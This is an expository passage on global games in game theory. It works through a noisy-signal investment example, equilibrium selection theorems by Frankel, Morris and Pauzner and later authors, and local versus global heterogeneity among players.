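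Suppose that payoffs are continuous, supermodular in a player's own action, and have increasing differences in his action and the distribution of everyone's actions. Then the players' highest surviving actions form an equilibrium, and so do their lowest. The game therefore has exactly one equilibrium if and only if each player has exactly one surviving action for every belief he might hold.

### How noisy signals force the extremes together

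In 1993 Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced global games, in which each player sees a slightly noisy signal of an underlying state that affects everyone's payoffs. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) surveys the theory and works through an example from the 1993 paper.

Two players each decide whether to invest. A player who invests gets the state s if the other also invests and s − 1 if the other does not. A player who stays out gets 0. If both players know s and it lies between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria without randomisation, one in which both invest and one in which both stay out.

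Now suppose that player i sees only a signal xᵢ = s + εᵢ, where the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The prior on s is uniform over all real numbers. No probability distribution has this property, but a player's beliefs after seeing a signal are still well defined. A player who sees x believes that s has mean x and that the other player's signal is normally distributed with mean x and standard deviation σ√2.

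If the other player invests above a cutoff c, investing has the expected payoff

x − Φ((c − x)/(√2σ)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and the second term is the probability that the other player stays out. This payoff rises with x and falls with c. The best reply is therefore to invest above some cutoff β(c), which rises with c.

1. A player with a signal below 0 stays out, since he would expect to lose money even if the other were certain to invest. A player with a signal above 1 invests, since he expects to make money even alone. These ranges of signals are the dominance regions.
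2. Each player now knows that the other stays out below 0 and invests above 1. The most favourable remaining case for investing is that the other invests at every signal above 0. Even then, a player should stay out below β(0). In the least favourable case, the other invests only above 1, and a player should still invest above β(1).
3. The players repeat the reasoning with the new limits.

With σ = 0.1, the limits move as follows.

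| Round | Stay out below | Invest above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.852 |
| 3 | 0.245 | 0.755 |
| 4 | 0.314 | 0.686 |
| 5 | 0.363 | 0.637 |

Each column converges to a cutoff c that is a best reply to itself. A player whose signal is exactly c thinks the other's signal is equally likely to be above or below c, so he expects c − 1/2 from investing. He must be indifferent, so c = 1/2. Both columns therefore have the same limit, and the only strategy that survives is to invest above 1/2 and not below it. Either choice is possible at exactly 1/2.

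The dominance regions start the elimination, and each player's belief that the other's signal is lower with probability 1/2 determines where it ends. That endpoint does not depend on σ, but elimination takes more rounds when the errors are smaller. Near 1/2, each round leaves about 74% of the distance to 1/2 when σ = 0.1 and about 97% when σ = 0.01. When σ = 0, elimination stops after the first round, and every cutoff between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium.

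#### What the players know

Suppose that σ = 0.01 and both players see 0.4. Each would expect to earn 0.4 if both invested. If it were common knowledge that s is above 0.2, investing together would be an equilibrium. By Morris and Shin's formula, each player is at least 99% sure that s is above 0.2, at least 99% sure that the other is at least 99% sure, and so on for six levels but not seven. Both nevertheless stay out in the unique equilibrium. Investing together would be profitable at every state above 0, so this equilibrium is inefficient whenever s is between 0 and 1/2.

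#### When nothing starts the elimination

One of Balbus and colleagues' examples shows that the least and greatest equilibria can differ without dominance regions at both ends. Players around a circle choose a risky or a safe target. The risky target is a good choice only if the state is good and enough others choose it too. If the state is good, a message travels around the circle, perhaps many times, until it stops at a random moment. Everyone always choosing the safe target is an equilibrium. Everyone always choosing the risky one is also an equilibrium, because in the bad state a player who expects the others to do so earns 0 either way.

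If we require players who have received no message to choose the safe target, only the safe equilibrium remains. The earliest recipient to choose the risky target would expect fewer than half of the others to do the same, because the message may already have stopped. In the example, the risky target is worth choosing only if a player expects more than half of the others to choose it.

#### Many players

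The investment example also works with a continuum of players, if investing pays s − 1 + l when a share l of the others invest. A player whose signal equals the common cutoff considers every value of l between 0 and 1 equally likely, because his signal says nothing about his rank among the players. Morris and Shin prove the general result for two actions. Let π(l, s) be the gain from the higher action, and suppose that it never falls with l or s, that there are dominance regions at both ends and that a mild continuity condition holds. With a uniform prior and payoffs that depend on a player's own signal, the only surviving cutoff is the value s* that solves

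∫₀¹ π(l, s*) dl = 0.

For example, suppose a project costs each participant 0.3 and pays a participant with signal s 1 if the share of players who join is at least 1 − s. A player who considers all shares equally likely expects success with probability s, so he joins if s is above 0.3. This threshold is the same for any size and distribution of the signal errors. With other priors, or payoffs that depend on the state itself, the threshold approaches 0.3 as the errors shrink.

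Balbus and colleagues remove the prior from the example with payoff s − 1 + l. Suppose that a player expects a share between 1/2 − ε and 1/2 + ε of the others to be no more optimistic than he is, that he expects at least a share 1 − ε of the others to believe the same about themselves, and so on without end. Then investing is his only rationalizable action if he expects s to be above 1/2 + 2ε.

Morris and Shin show that if complementarity fails at the cutoff s*, so that π falls with l over some range there, the cutoff strategy is not an equilibrium for some error distributions. A condition weaker than complementarity, that π changes sign at most once as l rises, still gives exactly one symmetric cutoff equilibrium if higher signals are relatively more likely in higher states. That result does not rule out equilibria in non-monotone strategies. Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner ruled them out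 in a model of bank runs, but only for uniformly distributed errors.

### The general theorem

Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003), in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, extend the result to any finite number of players, who may have many actions and different payoffs. Basteck, Daniëls and Heinemann (2013), in *Characterising Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, state the assumptions for finite action sets:

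- At every state, each player's payoff has increasing differences in his own and the others' actions.
- Each player's lowest action is strictly dominant at low enough states, and his highest action at high enough states.
- Between these regions, the gain from a higher action rises with the state at no less than some fixed positive rate, for any given actions of the others.
- Payoffs are continuous in the state.
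- The state has a continuous density on an interval that extends into both dominance regions. Each signal is the state plus an independent error, with a density and a bounded range.

If players choose from a continuum of actions, payoffs must also be continuous in actions, with a Lipschitz bound on how fast they change with any player's action.

**Theorem (Frankel, Morris and Pauzner).** As the errors shrink to zero, all strategies that survive repeated elimination converge to a single profile of increasing pure strategies. With finitely many actions, convergence can fail only at the finitely many signals where this profile jumps.

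The proof begins with a uniform prior and payoffs that depend on a player's own signal. Players need higher signals to raise their actions in the least equilibrium than in the greatest. The proof then shifts all the strategies in the least equilibrium towards lower signals, by the smallest distance δ that puts them on or above the greatest equilibrium everywhere. Some player then raises their action past some level at a signal x in the greatest equilibrium and past the same level at x + δ in the least.

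With a uniform prior, a player's beliefs about how far the others' signals are from his own are the same at every signal. The player at x + δ in the least equilibrium therefore expects the others' actions to be at least as high as the player at x expects in the greatest equilibrium. His signal is also higher by δ, so if δ were positive, he would have strictly more reason to choose the higher action and would already have chosen it at a lower signal. So δ = 0, and the two equilibria coincide. In the investment example, a player at a cutoff of 0.4 would expect −0.1 from investing and one at a cutoff of 0.6 would expect 0.1, so at most one of these cutoffs could be an equilibrium.

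With any other continuous prior, when the errors are small, a player considers only a narrow range of states possible. The prior is almost flat over that range, so the argument holds, but only approximately. Basteck and colleagues note that the game may have several equilibria for any given size of error, though they all converge to the same limit as the errors shrink.

### Does the selected equilibrium depend on the errors?

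The theorem fixes the distribution of the errors before shrinking them, so a different distribution could lead to a different limit, and Frankel and colleagues find that it sometimes does.

With two players and two actions, it does not. Oyama's (2024) lecture slides, *Global Games*, give a short proof for the case of complements. Let p₁(s) be the lowest probability of player 2 investing at which player 1 is willing to invest in state s, and define p₂(s) similarly. Suppose each player i invests when their signal is above a cutoff cᵢ. With a uniform prior, the probability that player 2's signal is above c₂ when player 1's is c₁ and the probability that player 1's is above c₁ when player 2's is c₂ sum to 1. Each player is indifferent at their cutoff, so p₁(c₁) + p₂(c₂) = 1. As the signal errors shrink, both cutoffs converge to the state where p₁(s) + p₂(s) = 1. Investing is called risk dominant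 above this state.

For example, suppose player 1 has the payoffs above, while player 2 earns s + 0.4 if both invest and s − 0.6 if she invests alone. Then p₁ = 1 − s and p₂ = 0.6 − s, and both cutoffs converge to 0.3 as σ → 0. With σ = 0.01 they are about 0.304 and 0.296. Player 1 needs to be more confident than player 2 that the other will invest, and this small gap makes him about 70% sure at his cutoff.

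Basteck and colleagues collect the cases in which the numbers of players and actions alone guarantee that the error distribution does not matter.

| Players | Identical payoff functions | Different payoff functions |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Up to three actions each | One player has only two actions |
| Three or more | Two actions each | No guarantee, even with two actions each |

In Morris and Shin's example of one large trader and many small ones deciding whether to attack a currency, the outcome depends on whose signals are more precise.

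Basteck and colleagues prove that the selected equilibrium at a state depends only on the payoffs at that state and the error distribution, not on the prior or on payoffs at other states. To find the highest selected equilibrium, one can keep the payoffs fixed at all signals above 0, make the lowest action dominant at signals below 0, and see how high actions rise in the greatest equilibrium. In the investment example with fixed payoffs, a player at any cutoff expects s − 1/2 from investing, so players with high signals invest if s is above 1/2, and nobody invests if it is below 1/2.

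#### Signals about the whole payoff table

The general theorem assumes a single state that makes all higher actions more attractive. Carlsson and van Damme allowed errors in every entry of the payoff table, and with two actions the limit was still unique. *Essays on Information Economics* (Veiel, 2025) shows that the limit may not be unique in two-player games of strategic complements with more than two actions. When the errors are symmetric, the limit is unique only if the payoffs have a generalized ordinal potential, a function of the action profile that rises whenever a player gains by changing his own action. No such function exists if a chain of these beneficial changes can lead back to its starting point.

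In *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games*, Golden (2026) rules out these cycles when each player's payoff is the product of a function of his own action and a function of the other's, such as a₁(a₂ − 2). By Veiel's theorem, the limit is then unique for any number of actions. This class is narrow because the other player's action determines only whether higher or lower actions are better, so unless a player is indifferent, his best reply is always his highest or lowest action. Golden also constructs a game with a cycle in which each player has three actions and each payoff is the sum of two such products.

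### Two kinds of difference between players

Global games and the contraction argument both obtain uniqueness from differences between players, which Morris and Shin divide into local and global heterogeneity. Global games rely on local heterogeneity, where each player knows that the others' payoffs are close but not identical to his own, and very small differences are enough. The contraction argument relies on global heterogeneity, where every type holds the same diffuse beliefs about the others, as with independent types, and the differences must be large.

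Mason and Valentinyi explain the contrast between global games and the contraction argument using the probability a player assigns to the other's type being lower than his own. In a global game, this probability must stay nearly constant as his type varies, which happens when types are very close together and highly correlated. The contraction argument instead requires that types reveal little about each other and that no narrow range of types is too likely.

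The investment game with k = 1 and b = 1 has the same payoffs as the example above. When types are independent and uniform on [0,1], every cutoff is an equilibrium, because type x believes that the other's type is lower with probability x. With closely correlated signals, that probability is always 1/2, and only the cutoff 1/2 remains. If types are instead independent and uniform on [−1, 2], the probability is (x + 1)/3, which rises more slowly than x, so again only the cutoff 1/2 remains.

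Correlation affects the two conditions for normal types in Mason and Valentinyi's 2003 paper differently. With b = 1, the conditions require the following minimum standard deviations of types.

| Correlation of types | Every best reply is a cutoff strategy above | Only one cutoff is an equilibrium above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 2.80 | 0.03 |

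When actions are strategic complements and types are normal and positively correlated, the least and greatest equilibria are in cutoff strategies, so the second condition alone is enough. That condition becomes easier to meet as the correlation rises.

More noise can therefore create extra equilibria. Suppose the state in the investment example is normal with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, and players invest when their expected value of s is above a cutoff. If the signal errors have a standard deviation of 0.02, the only equilibrium cutoff is 0.5. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, there are also equilibria with cutoffs of about 0.045 and 0.955. Noisier signals make players rely more on the prior, which they all share. The condition Morris and Shin derive for this model matches the one in the last column of the table.

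Unlike the contraction argument, global games need both complements and dominance regions, but they allow the other players' choices to have a large effect.

Local heterogeneity does not require private information. Morris and Shin describe players spread along a line, where a player at location x earns x − 1 + l from investing and l is the share of nearby players who invest. Everyone knows everyone's location, yet only the cutoff 1/2 is an equilibrium, for the same reasons as in the example with signals. If the payoff is instead ψ(x) − 1 + l, where ψ is below 1/2 everywhere and negative on some stretch of the line, and players care only about near neighbours, then nobody invests. Players on that stretch never invest. Those at its edge see about half of their neighbours staying out, so they stay out too, and this spreads along the whole line.
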